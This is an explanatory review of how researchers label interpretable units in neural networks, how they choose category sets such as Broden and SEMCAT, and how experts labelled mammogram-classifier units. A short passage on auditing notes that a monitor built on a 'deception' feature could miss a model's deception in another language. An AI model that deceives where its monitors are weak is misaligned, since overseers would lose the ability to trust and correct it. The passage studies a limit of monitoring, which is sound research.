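# Expert labels for interpretable units in neural networks, and how far they generalise across semantic categories

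## What units, labels and semantic categories are

Researchers can explain an artificial neural network by labelling its units, which means naming what its individual parts respond to. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. A unit is a component that produces one of these numbers. To label a unit, researchers look at the inputs for which its number is high and describe what those inputs have in common in a word or short phrase. For a network that reads mammograms, the label might be "spiculated masses" (lumps with spiky edges); for a language model, it might be "political leaders". Labels come from people, often with training in the domain, or from language models, and researchers may check them against a list of categories that people drew up. The important question about any label is how far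 it holds beyond the inputs its writer considered.

### Three kinds of unit

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2017) uses 50,000 words with 300 numbers each. Each of the 300 positions, or dimensions, is a unit. Every word has a value in every dimension, so a researcher can inspect a dimension by sorting the vocabulary by that value and reading both ends of the list, since a dimension can mark out a group of words by low values as well as high ones.

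Convolutional networks process images by sliding small filters across them. Each filter produces a map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. The filter and its map together form a channel, and the channel is the unit. Many papers call it a neuron, but others avoid the word because it suggests brain cells. Unlike an embedding dimension, a channel records location, so researchers can see which part of a photograph activated it, cut that part out and show it to a labeller.

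In language models the obvious candidate would be the single neuron, and it often makes a poor unit. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits that. A possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the model's activations at some layer, a vector x, and rewrites them as a sum:

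x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f is a number, zero or positive, that gives the amount of that direction present in x. Training aims to make the sum accurate with as few non-zero f's as possible. There are usually far more directions than x has dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The unit is an SAE feature, which is one direction together with its f. Unlike a dimension or a channel, it belongs to the SAE and not to the network being studied, and an SAE of a different size would give a different list of features. The literature also uses "feature" loosely for anything a network represents, but "SAE feature" has only the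 narrow sense.

### How a unit gets its label

Researchers label units in much the same way in all three settings. They run a collection of inputs, called the probe dataset, through the model and record the unit's activation on each. They keep the few inputs with the highest activations and mark the patch of image or stretch of text that activated the unit. Then someone names what the marked parts have in common. For an embedding, the probe dataset is the vocabulary.

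A hypothetical channel in an image classifier responds most strongly, in a probe dataset of photographs, to zebras, tigers, football shirts and pyjamas. The highlighted patches all lie on the stripes, so the labeller writes "striped".

Labels can come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, or from specialists. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) used crowd workers. For each unit, they saw the 60 image regions that activated it most, named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and put the theme into one of six groups, which ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The task included three images that plainly did not belong, to check that workers were attentive. Researchers turn to specialists when recognising the theme takes training. For *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*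 (2018), Wu, Peck and colleagues turned to breast radiologists and a medical physicist. An expert label is one that such a specialist wrote or confirmed.

SAEs can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes each label after looking at the feature's top examples. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the SAE features of a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They showed it only the text, because other researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4 models read X-rays. Such labels have medical content, but they are expert labels only if a clinician confirms them. Some language models consist partly of interchangeable blocks that engineers also call experts, and the "expert labels" in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) are labels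 that GPT-5.5 wrote for those blocks.

An explainer no longer has to work from inputs in a collection. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that generates text meant to activate a given SAE feature, and the explainer can use that text instead.

All these routes share a weakness because the top of the list shows only a selected part of the unit's behaviour. A theme that is obvious there may become less common lower down. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) therefore plots the images of a class across a unit's whole range of activation, including those with low or zero activation. For the invented channel, this would mean collecting every striped photograph in the probe dataset, including those that barely activate it.

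*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) treats a label as a prediction that the unit will respond whenever the content the label names is present. A unit labelled "stripes" can fail to match its label in two ways. It may not respond to a striped photograph, and the miss rate is the fraction of striped photographs for which this happens. If the unit does not respond to 10 of 50 striped photographs, its miss rate is 20%. It may also respond to things without stripes, which the miss rate does not measure. Bricken and colleagues therefore ask both whether the context is usually present when the unit is on (specificity) and whether the unit is usually on when the context is present (sensitivity).

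For channels, intersection over union (IoU) penalises both errors. It takes the region where the channel responds and the region a person has outlined as striped, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose the channel highlights 300 pixels, the outline covers 500, and 200 pixels lie in both. Together they cover 600 pixels, so the IoU is 200/600, or about 0.33.

### Concepts, categories and category sets

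A concept is one thing that a label can name, such as "dog" or "striped". A semantic category is a group of related concepts or words, such as animals, textures or calcifications in breast tissue. The category set is all the categories and concepts that researchers judge the units against. For example, "striped" belongs to the category of textures, which might be one of half a dozen categories in the set.

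Network Dissection, a scoring method by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), pairs a channel with a single concept, whereas Şenel and colleagues pair an embedding dimension with a whole category and look for that category's words at either end of the sorted list. A channel that matches the concept "striped" should not respond to polka dots, but a unit that matches the category "textures" should respond to stripes, dots and wood grain. If it responded only to stripes, it would be a poor match for the category. Comparing success rates between the two kinds of study therefore requires some caution.

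Researchers normally choose the categories before labelling, but the order can be reversed. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, a language model first labels each block freely, then sorts the labels into domains such as computing. Categories made this way fit the labels by construction, so they are convenient for browsing but less useful as an independent check.

Two easily confused fractions describe how well a set of units and a category set cover each other. The share of units labelled is the fraction of a model's units that match a concept in the category set. The share of concepts found is the fraction of concepts in the set that at least one unit matches. Suppose a layer has 256 channels and the set has 1,000 concepts. If 64 channels match a concept, the share of units labelled is 25%. If those 64 channels match only 40 different concepts, because some match the same one, the share of concepts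 found is 4%. Adding concepts to the set can raise the share of units labelled while lowering the share of concepts found. A channel's label also depends on which concepts the set includes. If the set had no entry for "striped", a channel that responds to stripes would go unlabelled or get a near match such as "zebra".

### What people use labels for

In auditing, investigators use labels to decide which parts of a model to watch. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic lists SAE features among the tools it used to investigate the model's behaviour for its alignment assessment. Karne gives the example of a researcher who monitors a unit labelled "deception". If the unit responds to deception in English but only weakly in Russian, the monitor may miss deception in Russian, and the researcher could not tell this from the label. Newer tools translate a model's activations directly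 into sentences. SAEs discover concepts without supervision, but someone still has to interpret what they find, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers.

An auditor may also want more information than a label provides. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes the concepts active in a system from the system's attitudes, meaning what it believes or aims at. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A unit labelled "deception" could be active because a text is about lying, because the system suspects the user is lying, or because the system intends to lie.

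Physicians have to justify their decisions and document their reasoning, and a probability of cancer alone does little to help them do so. *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) explains a network's prediction for a mammogram by finding the units that contributed most to it and looking up the labels that experts gave those units. The experts wrote these labels while looking at other patients' images. If a unit represents something else in this patient's image, the clinician gets a fluent but false explanation.

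Steering changes the model's output. An engineer adds a unit's direction to the model's activations to get more of a concept in the text, or subtracts it to get less. Bouzid and colleagues give the example of a report-drafting model, which an engineer might steer away from pathologies it handles unreliably or towards fuller descriptions of medical devices. The engineer chooses the unit by its label, so if the label is wrong, steering will change something other than what the engineer intended.

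*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, offers its labels only as brief aids to reading its tables and warns against treating them as definitive names. This seems a sensible default for untested labels.

### Four meanings of "does the label generalise?"

Researchers use the same phrase for four different tests, and a label can pass one and fail the next.

The mildest test checks whether a label holds for unseen members of the same category, drawn from the same material. Suppose the probe dataset holds 100 photographs of striped animals and clothes. The labeller works from 60 of them, and the other 40 are used to test whether the channel responds there too. Şenel and colleagues do this with words: they fit each category on a random 60% of its words and check whether the remaining 40% rank high for that category. If the test fails, the label describes little more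 than a few particular photographs. Success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random split makes the two sets resemble each other. For example, the shirts in both sets may all come from the same sports catalogue.

Applying a label to other data or another language is harder, even though the concept stays the same. The channel's label is based on colour photographs, and the channel may not respond to a pencil drawing of a zebra or a tiger in a grainy night-time camera image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) sets up a similar test for a unit that locates airplanes. It takes a network trained on photographs of places and checks the unit on ImageNet, which has different images and classes. If the "striped" unit were an SAE feature in a language model, the natural test would be whether it responds to the French "rayé" as it does to the English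 word. Karne uses the same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, to distinguish a change of alphabet from a change of language.

A held-out category is one that researchers keep out of the labelling stage and use only for testing. The labeller of the invented channel saw animals and clothes, so buildings and household goods could be held out. The label "striped" predicts a response to a lighthouse with painted bands, but none to a plain brick tower, a radiator, a comb or a flight of stairs. If the channel responds to all of these, it probably detects any row of parallel edges, and the label was too narrow. Zebras and pyjamas could not have shown this, because both labels predict a response to them. The test needs real categories, because a lack of response to random noise shows only that a unit ignores strange inputs, and *A Geometric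 View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against conflating the results of such artificial tests with results on semantic classes that were truly held out.

In the remaining sense, generalisation means that the labelling procedure works as well for one kind of category as for another. A procedure that labels nearly every texture unit correctly may not do as well, with the same number of top images and the same instructions, for units that respond to objects, types of room or diagnoses. Stripes are visible at a glance in a small patch, but a kitchen may not be, and recognising a malignant calcification takes a radiologist. The "striped" channel alone is not enough to test this, which requires a fair number of units from each kind of category, labelled by the same people under the same conditions.

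## Choosing the set of semantic categories

Researchers have to choose a list of categories before they can check labels against it, and that choice limits every later result. They have to decide where the categories come from, how many to include, how broad each should be, what relation joins the members of a category, and how many examples each one needs. These decisions affect one another. For example, with a fixed number of annotated images, more concepts mean fewer examples of each. Two sets from 2017, Broden for images and SEMCAT for words, are useful examples because their makers wrote down the rules they followed.

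### Broden: concepts from existing image datasets

To compute the IoU between a channel and a concept, researchers need images in which someone has outlined the concept. Drawing outlines is slow, so Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, merged datasets that already had annotations into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden). Broden takes scenes, objects and parts from the ADE dataset, more objects and parts from two versions of the Pascal dataset, materials from OpenSurfaces, and textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program then labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. Broden has 1,197 concepts of six kinds.

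| Kind | Concepts | Average samples per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts by kind add up to 1,376, presumably because some words count under more than one kind.

The original datasets use different words for the same things, so Zhou and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym. They excluded 29 synonyms as too general, such as "machine", which can mean a car and could have caused cars to be merged with other machines. Every concept had to correspond to an English word. They ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than 10 samples. A pixel can belong to several concepts. For example, a pixel with the Pascal label "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", as "leg" and as a colour such as "black".

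Merging datasets made a large set practical, and the range from colours to whole scenes lets researchers compare early layers of a network with later ones. The rules also have drawbacks. Without words for position, a channel that responds only to left legs can at best be a mediocre match for "leg". The evidence is also uneven, since the average colour has over a thousand times as many samples as the average scene. And the original datasets contain what their makers wanted computers to recognise, which may not be what a network's units respond to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. In one example, people described a channel as "horizontal lines", but the best match in Broden was "crosswalk", a label that would not lead a reader to expect the channel to respond to a window blind.

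### SEMCAT: categories from educational word lists

Şenel and colleagues used categories made by people to interpret word embeddings. They decided against deriving categories from the embedding itself, by grouping words with similar values, because such groups may not correspond to anything people recognise. Using categories made by people also lets researchers find which of them the embedding fails to capture, which they could not do with groups derived from the embedding.

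An earlier study of embedding dimensions had used HyperLex, a dataset with 1,399 categories. Şenel and colleagues rejected it because it has only 1,752 different words, about two per category. Their method needs to estimate how a category's words spread out along a dimension, and two words are too few for that. Setting words aside for testing makes the problem worse. With a 60/40 split, an average SEMCAT category of 91 words provides about 55 words for fitting and 36 for testing, whereas a HyperLex category provides one of each.

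They also objected that HyperLex uses only one relation, "is a kind of", as in "a bed is a kind of furniture". People also group words as parts of a whole, as opposites or synonyms, and by properties that dictionaries don't list. For example, they may group sun, lemon and honey by colour, or snail, tractor and tortoise by slowness.

Şenel and colleagues built SEMCAT from 168 word lists that a website publishes for teaching. They removed lists based only on grammar or form, such as verbs, adverbs or compound words, and several they considered too specific, such as Chinese New Year and good luck symbols. They also dropped words outside the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia, which was the vocabulary of their embedding. This left 110 categories and 6,559 different words. The categories average 91 words, so the average word appears in about one and a half categories.

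The categories are mostly themes. "Cooking" includes boil, dough, grill and oil, and "science" includes atom, laboratory, scientist and theory. Themes suit word embeddings because words about cooking tend to appear near one another in text. But a match with "cooking" does not show whether the dimension tracks food, heat or kitchens. Categories also overlap. SEMCAT has both "science" and "sciences", the latter with words such as astronomy and botany, and a dimension that matches one will probably match the other, so counting both would count much the same evidence twice. The filter for grammar is also a limitation, because a dimension that separates verbs from nouns would match no category.

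Şenel and colleagues say that no standard exists for what counts as a category, how many there should be or how broad they should be. SEMCAT is one reasonable selection, and others could have chosen different categories from the same word lists.

### How broad a category should be

The relation "is a kind of" is narrow, but unlike themes, it arranges concepts in levels. If "spaniel" does not fit a unit, a researcher can try "dog" and then "animal". *TaxoSAE* (2026) describes SAEs whose training rewards features for following such a hierarchy. Given a concept that was missing from their training, these SAEs tend to place it under the right broader concept. The hierarchies come from ConceptNet and Freebase, two public databases of general knowledge, and have only three levels, with at most 18 concepts at the bottom. How well the approach works with hundreds of categories is unknown.

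Larger hierarchies have gaps. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, labelled 512 channels of a scene classifier twice, once with outlines drawn by people and once with outlines drawn by a segmentation model, which divides an image into regions and names each one. For the strongest activations, the two rounds of labels shared only 56% of their concepts. Some of the differences were in breadth or wording, as when a channel was labelled "cdplayer" in one round and "videoplayer" in the other. La Rosa and Gilpin searched WordNet, a large database of relations between English words, for broader concepts that would unite such pairs. This worked for 4% of the concepts. Another 8%, such as "mountain" and "hill", occurred together in more than 75% of the images that activated the channel, but WordNet had no suitable broader concept for them,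 nor for "cushion" and "pillow".

The same paper has evidence on what people want from a label. It compares three ways of labelling 2,048 channels in a bird species classifier, using ratings from 1 to 5 that 100 participants gave to samples of the results. A general-purpose set often produced labels such as "bird" or "animal", which scored 3.83 for matching the highlighted regions but only 2.59 for relevance to the task. "Bird" fits almost any channel in a bird classifier, so readers learn very little from it. Labels from a set made for birds, with species, colours and body parts, scored 3.32 for matching and 4.30 for relevance. Labels from a set made for everyday scenes, such as "pool table" and "car", scored just 1.51 for relevance, although the probe dataset was also different in that case.

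La Rosa and Gilpin deal with breadth by dividing their concepts into subsets, such as whole birds and parts of birds, and searching either within one subset or across all of them. For one channel, searching all subsets gave the highest IoU, but searching only the parts showed that the channel also responded to particular parts of the birds. Reporting both results is more informative than choosing one level in advance.

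The units may also be broad or narrow. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for a family of SAEs trained on protein models, gives the example of an SAE with few features, where one may respond to every site where a protein binds metal. A larger SAE may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. A category set with only "metal binding" would fit the smaller SAE well but hide most of the detail in the larger one.

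### Ready-made professional vocabularies

In specialised fields, researchers can often use a profession's existing vocabulary, such as BI-RADS for mammograms. The terms have definitions, and databases may already record where each one applies, so a program can score thousands of units without asking an expert about each. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, matched the SAE features of a protein model to biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from Swiss-Prot, a manually annotated database. They found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a layer, corresponding to up to 143 concepts.

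A borrowed vocabulary is also independent of the models under study, so it can be used to compare them. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 159 classes from existing map products to examine a model of satellite data, leaving out classes too rare in the sample to score. It counts the classes that at least one unit can distinguish, as measured by AUROC, the probability that the unit ranks a random place in the class above a random place outside it (0.5 is chance). At a lenient threshold of 0.60, the dimensions of the original embedding distinguished 151 classes, and the SAEs distinguished between 111 and 146. These totals would not be comparable if each set of units had been given its own list of labels.

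However, a professional vocabulary covers only what the profession has noticed and named. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted concepts the program had learned and taught them to grandmasters. A list of established chess terms would be a poor tool for finding concepts that grandmasters don't already know.

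### Closed lists and open labels

Broden is a closed list, so a unit gets a label from the list or none. The alternative is an open label, which a person or a language model writes freely. CLIP-Dissect, a labelling method from 2023, falls between the two because it uses a closed list but needs no outlines. It relies on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, so the researcher supplies only images and a list of words.

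CLIP-Dissect makes very long lists of candidate labels practical. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) gave it the 20,000 most common English words and applied it to several image models. After they discarded weak matches, only 1,450 words remained as labels. They then had two chatbots sort these words into nine categories and corrected the result by hand. The largest category was objects and machines, with 449 words, but 127 words were abstract, 43 were names and 34 fitted nowhere. It is hard to say what one would expect to see in the image when a unit is labelled "itinerary" or "slashdot". A longer list is less likely to omit the right word but more likely to produce an accidental match. Because the nine categories were created after the labelling, they do not provide an independent check on the labels.

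A shorter list can suit a particular question better. For a vision model trained on what a small child saw and heard, *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) combines the words from the model's training with the class names of an object dataset. The added names make it possible to find units for things that appear in the training data but are never named there.

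Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, argued for abandoning fixed lists, since these cover only some of a network's units and cannot bring up anything unexpected. They showed crowd workers the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units. Many descriptions were correct but too general: people wrote "text" for a unit that responded specifically to text on screens. Hernandez and colleagues therefore trained a system, MILAN, to prefer descriptions d with a high value of

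log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

Here E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit. The constant λ, set to 0.2 in MILAN, controls the size of the penalty on common descriptions. "Text" has a high p(d), so a more specific phrase can score higher. One of MILAN's labels was "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in Broden.

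On a network it had not seen in training, MILAN produced labels closer to the human descriptions than Network Dissection did, scoring 0.38 against 0.24 on a measure of text similarity. Part of this gap probably arises because people wrote phrases, while Network Dissection produces single words.

MILAN learned from a fairly small set of descriptions, and Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) say in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that it often does badly on material unlike its training data. Their method instead uses general-purpose models. One model captions the images that activate a unit most, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the choice of label depends largely on how strongly the unit responds to these pictures. This step can expose a label that fits the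 original images only by coincidence. Crowd workers chose the resulting labels as the best description more than twice as often as those of the best competing method.

Open labels can also be too specific. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a unit that an automatic labeller named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet". The unit responded to handle-like fixtures in general, including what were more plausibly chainsaw handles. A closed list could also have produced a bad match, but it would have shown how the alternatives scored. With an open label, someone has to think of the alternatives.

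The largest open labelling in biology combines free text with 14 categories. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a group of GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 SAE features of a protein model. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254), while catalytic function has 1,189. Eleven categories account for 16,113 features, which leaves 271 for the other three if each feature has one category. Every feature received a description by design, so the 100% labelling rate is not evidence that the features are interpretable. In the study by Simon and Zou, however, a feature could fail to match any known concept.

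Biohub calls the descriptions "agent-generated", so they are not expert labels. Hu and colleagues offer a partial check. For each of the seven main classes of enzyme, they picked out the features that best distinguished it, and the descriptions agreed with known biochemistry. For example, the description of the best feature for hydrolases refers to their typical active site. This is encouraging, but they show six features per class, or 42 at most, and chose those with the strongest links to enzyme function. A description of a repeat or a disordered region could be much less accurate.

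Open labels are better for finding out what might be missing from a list, and a closed list is better for testing because it compares every unit with the same alternatives, so the two work best in turn. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a channel that appeared to respond to shops and shop windows, but the list contained neither, and the channel had received labels such as "trade name". After they added the missing concepts, the new label had a higher IoU than the old label's 0.093. An unsuitable addition would have done no harm, because the program keeps a new concept only if it fits better. Still, researchers who revise a list after looking at the images should expect a better score on those same images, so they need fresh images to tell whether the new label is really better.

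### Concepts that are hard to learn

A list may contain concepts that a model has little chance of learning. Many explanations rely on the assumption that concepts are easier to recognise than the classes they explain. For example, if a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower, then toilets and showers should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They trained a linear classifier to detect each Broden concept from the internal activations of a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the concept above the rest and adjusts for how common the concept is.

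The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene types they help to explain. On a dataset of birds, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes being explained.

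The comparison somewhat favours scenes, because their scores come from a network trained throughout to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for another purpose. (Using a network trained on scenes made no significant difference.) A low score for a concept may therefore reflect small objects or sparse annotation, even if the network represents the concept. Either way, if no unit matches "screen door", this is weak evidence that the network lacks such a unit, because the concept is hard to detect by any method.

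Lists written by language models have the same problem in a more obvious form. De Santis and colleagues found that such lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which does not appear in the data. They instead took their concepts from the image model, by training an SAE on it and having GPT-4.1 name the features. A classifier could then predict these concepts in new images of birds with an average AUROC of 90%, against 62% for concepts listed by a language model. On skin lesions the figures were 81% and 73%. Each method was tested on its own concepts, and a different model annotated the images for each, so the gap may partly reflect better annotation. Concepts taken from a network also cannot show what the network fails to represent, which is why Şenel and colleagues rejected the embedding's own groups.

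High accuracy from a classifier that has to base its decisions on a list of concepts does not necessarily show that the list is good. De Santis and colleagues explain that, with a large enough list, random words can give the same accuracy as the concepts, because the classifier recovers the information it needs whatever the names are.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied the people who read the explanations. They divided 125 crowd workers into groups. Most groups saw ten images, each with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked every concept as present or absent. They then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted.

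| Concepts in the list | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

People recognised fewer of the concepts as the lists grew. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with the short list and 1.4 with the long one, so haste may explain part of the decline. The accuracy of their guesses about the model hardly changed, and was little better than the 60.0% achieved by a group that saw example images but no concepts. Lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were preferred by 82% of people, and lists of 64 by 6%.

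Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from these results. The evidence for that exact number is weak, because recognition declined gradually, they did not test it with longer lists, and the limit depends mainly on participants' stated preferences. The participants were also laypeople looking at everyday scenes. Radiologists who know their vocabulary well might manage a longer list, but the findings they look for are harder to see, so they might not.

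Later work suggests that short lists often suffice. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, searched for the smallest groups of concepts that are enough to preserve or change an image model's prediction. A few short explanations accounted for the model's output on a large majority of the images. For text classifiers, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) compared sets of 10 to 50 automatically discovered concepts. Accuracy barely depended on the number, but above 20 the concepts became less meaningful and less distinct. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) compared several discovery methods and found that adding concepts consistently made explanations more faithful to the model for only two of them, and that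 those gains levelled off.

All of these limits concern how many concepts a person has to consider at once, and a category set can be much larger. Broden's 1,197 concepts cause no difficulty when a program makes the comparisons and gives each channel one label, but a person who has to search the whole list may well overlook the right label. It would probably be easier to pick one of the six kinds first and then choose among the concepts in it.

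## Having experts label the units

Specialists have little time and networks have hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers who want expert labels must decide which units to show, whom to show them to, and what to ask. Two 2018 studies of mammogram classifiers by Wu and colleagues are useful to compare step by step because they used the same images and nearly the same survey but selected their units differently.

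### The first mammogram study

Wu and colleagues took four standard image networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) already trained on everyday photographs and trained them further on a public collection of 2,500 breast examinations. They cut each mammogram into overlapping patches because whole images took too much memory. Each network learned to decide whether a patch contained a cancerous lesion. The training labels were only "positive" and "negative", so any unit that came to respond to calcifications (calcium deposits) did so without labels for that category.

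For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they then collected the top patches from other mammograms and highlighted the active regions for the experts.

The experts were two radiologists specialising in breast imaging and a medical physicist, all three authors of the paper. They used a web survey to label 40 to 50 units from one network at a time. Wu and colleagues chose some units because their top patches all or mostly contained cancer, and others at random. An expert first saw a small preview of each unit and formed a guess, then opened a page with more patches and the whole mammogram around them. The expert then answered the question "Do these images show recognizable phenomena?" If the answer was yes, the expert described each phenomenon in free text and stated how it related to breast cancer. The survey saved each answer immediately so that experts could stop when they were tired.

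Wu and colleagues then compared the labels of 134 units with BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology. Radiologists use its lexicon to describe what they see in standard terms, and its numerical scale to rate the risk of cancer. These are some of the matches:

| Expert label | BI-RADS category |
|---|---|
| masses with spiculated edge | Mass (margin) |
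| calcifications, innumerable | Calcification |
| fatty breast texture | Breast composition |
| architectural distortion | Associated features |
| calcification adjacent to masses | Calcification, mass |
| high density area, large calcifications | Breast composition |
| advanced cancers | Mass |
| pectoralis muscle | none |

All four networks had units for advanced cancers, large benign masses and obvious calcifications. Wu and colleagues call their comparison of the units with the lexicon qualitative, and they do not count how many of the 134 units matched a category. A count would have needed rules for matching, because some labels are hard to place. They listed "High density area, large calcifications" only under breast composition, although the lexicon has a category for calcifications, and "advanced cancers" is more a diagnosis than a description of a mass.

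### DeepMiner: choosing units by influence

A unit can have a clear label and still hardly affect the network's output. In *DeepMiner*, Wu and colleagues therefore asked experts only about units that mattered to the classification. They used a single network, ResNet-152, which now sorted patches into normal, benign and malignant. For each image and class they calculated

influence of a unit = its highest activation on the image × its weight for the class

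The network's final layer multiplies the unit's activation by this weight when it computes the score for that class. A unit with activation 5 and weight 0.2 has an influence of 1.0, less than the 1.6 of a unit with activation 2 and weight 0.8.

The last convolutional layer had 2,048 units. For each of the three classes, Wu and colleagues selected the 20 units that were most often influential, 60 in all. To see how much this selection covered, they listed the eight most influential units for every test image. Each class's 20 units, though only about 1% of the layer, made up on average 4.7 of the eight for the normal class (59.27%), 5.6 for benign (69.77%) and 6.1 for malignant (75.82%).

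These percentages cover the units that experts saw, including those that no expert could name, so the share with a usable label may be lower. The formula is also an approximation. The network averages each unit's map before applying the weights, so the formula overstates the influence of a unit with one small bright spot.

A radiologist and a medical physicist specialising in mammography labelled the 60 units. They saw dozens of top patches for each unit. Pointing at a patch displayed the full mammogram with the patch outlined in red. At least one of the two experts named a medical phenomenon for 45 units.

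Wu and colleagues used these labels to explain predictions on held-out mammograms, then compared the explanations with the radiologists' original reports. They measured the average similarity between the word embeddings of a label and those of a report, with 1 as the maximum. The label of the most influential unit scored 0.627 on average, and those of the top eight units together scored 0.533.

The score of 0.627 is hard to judge because there is no baseline. If Wu and colleagues had shuffled the labels among the units and scored them again, the result might have been 0.2 or 0.6. A fairly high baseline is plausible, since words from mammography occur in similar texts and so have similar embeddings. Even "benign" and "malignant" are probably close together. A low score would not prove a label wrong, because Wu and colleagues hope eventually to find phenomena that radiologists do not normally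 report, and a correct label for one of those would match the report badly.

### What "named by at least one expert" leaves open

At least one of the two experts named 45 of the 60 units, or 75%. Both may have named the same 45 units, or each may have named 30, with only 15 in common. Two people who each named half the units independently would be expected to produce the second pattern, with at least one naming 75% of the units and both naming 25%.

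The criterion also gets easier to meet as more experts are added. If three experts each independently name half the units, together they will name 87.5% of them. These percentages are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of experts.

A unit would count as named even if the two experts gave it conflicting names, for example if the radiologist wrote "spiculation" and the physicist wrote "dense tissue". A stricter count would include only units that both experts independently gave names with the same meaning. Neither mammogram study reports how many units met that standard.

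People are also good at finding themes in any set of pictures. The crowd workers who labelled units in scene classifiers in 2014 had to spot three planted images that did not belong, but the mammogram surveys had no such control. Adding a few fake units made of randomly chosen patches would have shown how often a radiologist names a phenomenon where there is none. This check would matter even more when the experts are authors who hope to find interpretable units.

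### Entangled units and the pectoralis muscle

In the first study, Wu and colleagues call some units entangled, for instance because their top patches mixed masses with calcifications. Such a unit might respond to either finding alone, or only to the two together. It might also respond to something they share, since both can look bright on an X-ray. If most of the top patches contain both findings, an expert can't distinguish these cases without also seeing how the unit responds to patches that contain each finding without the other.

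Whether a unit looks entangled also depends on the categories. Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) built *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting SAE features of a model that reads tissue images. The tool ranked features by how selectively they responded to single diagnoses, and labelled some pure and others mixed on that basis. Two pathologists then judged the features without seeing these labels. They confirmed all 50 features labelled pure, but also saw a single concept in 32 of the 38 labelled mixed. Most of these 32 responded to one kind of tissue structure that occurs in several diagnoses, so they looked mixed only when categorised by diagnosis.

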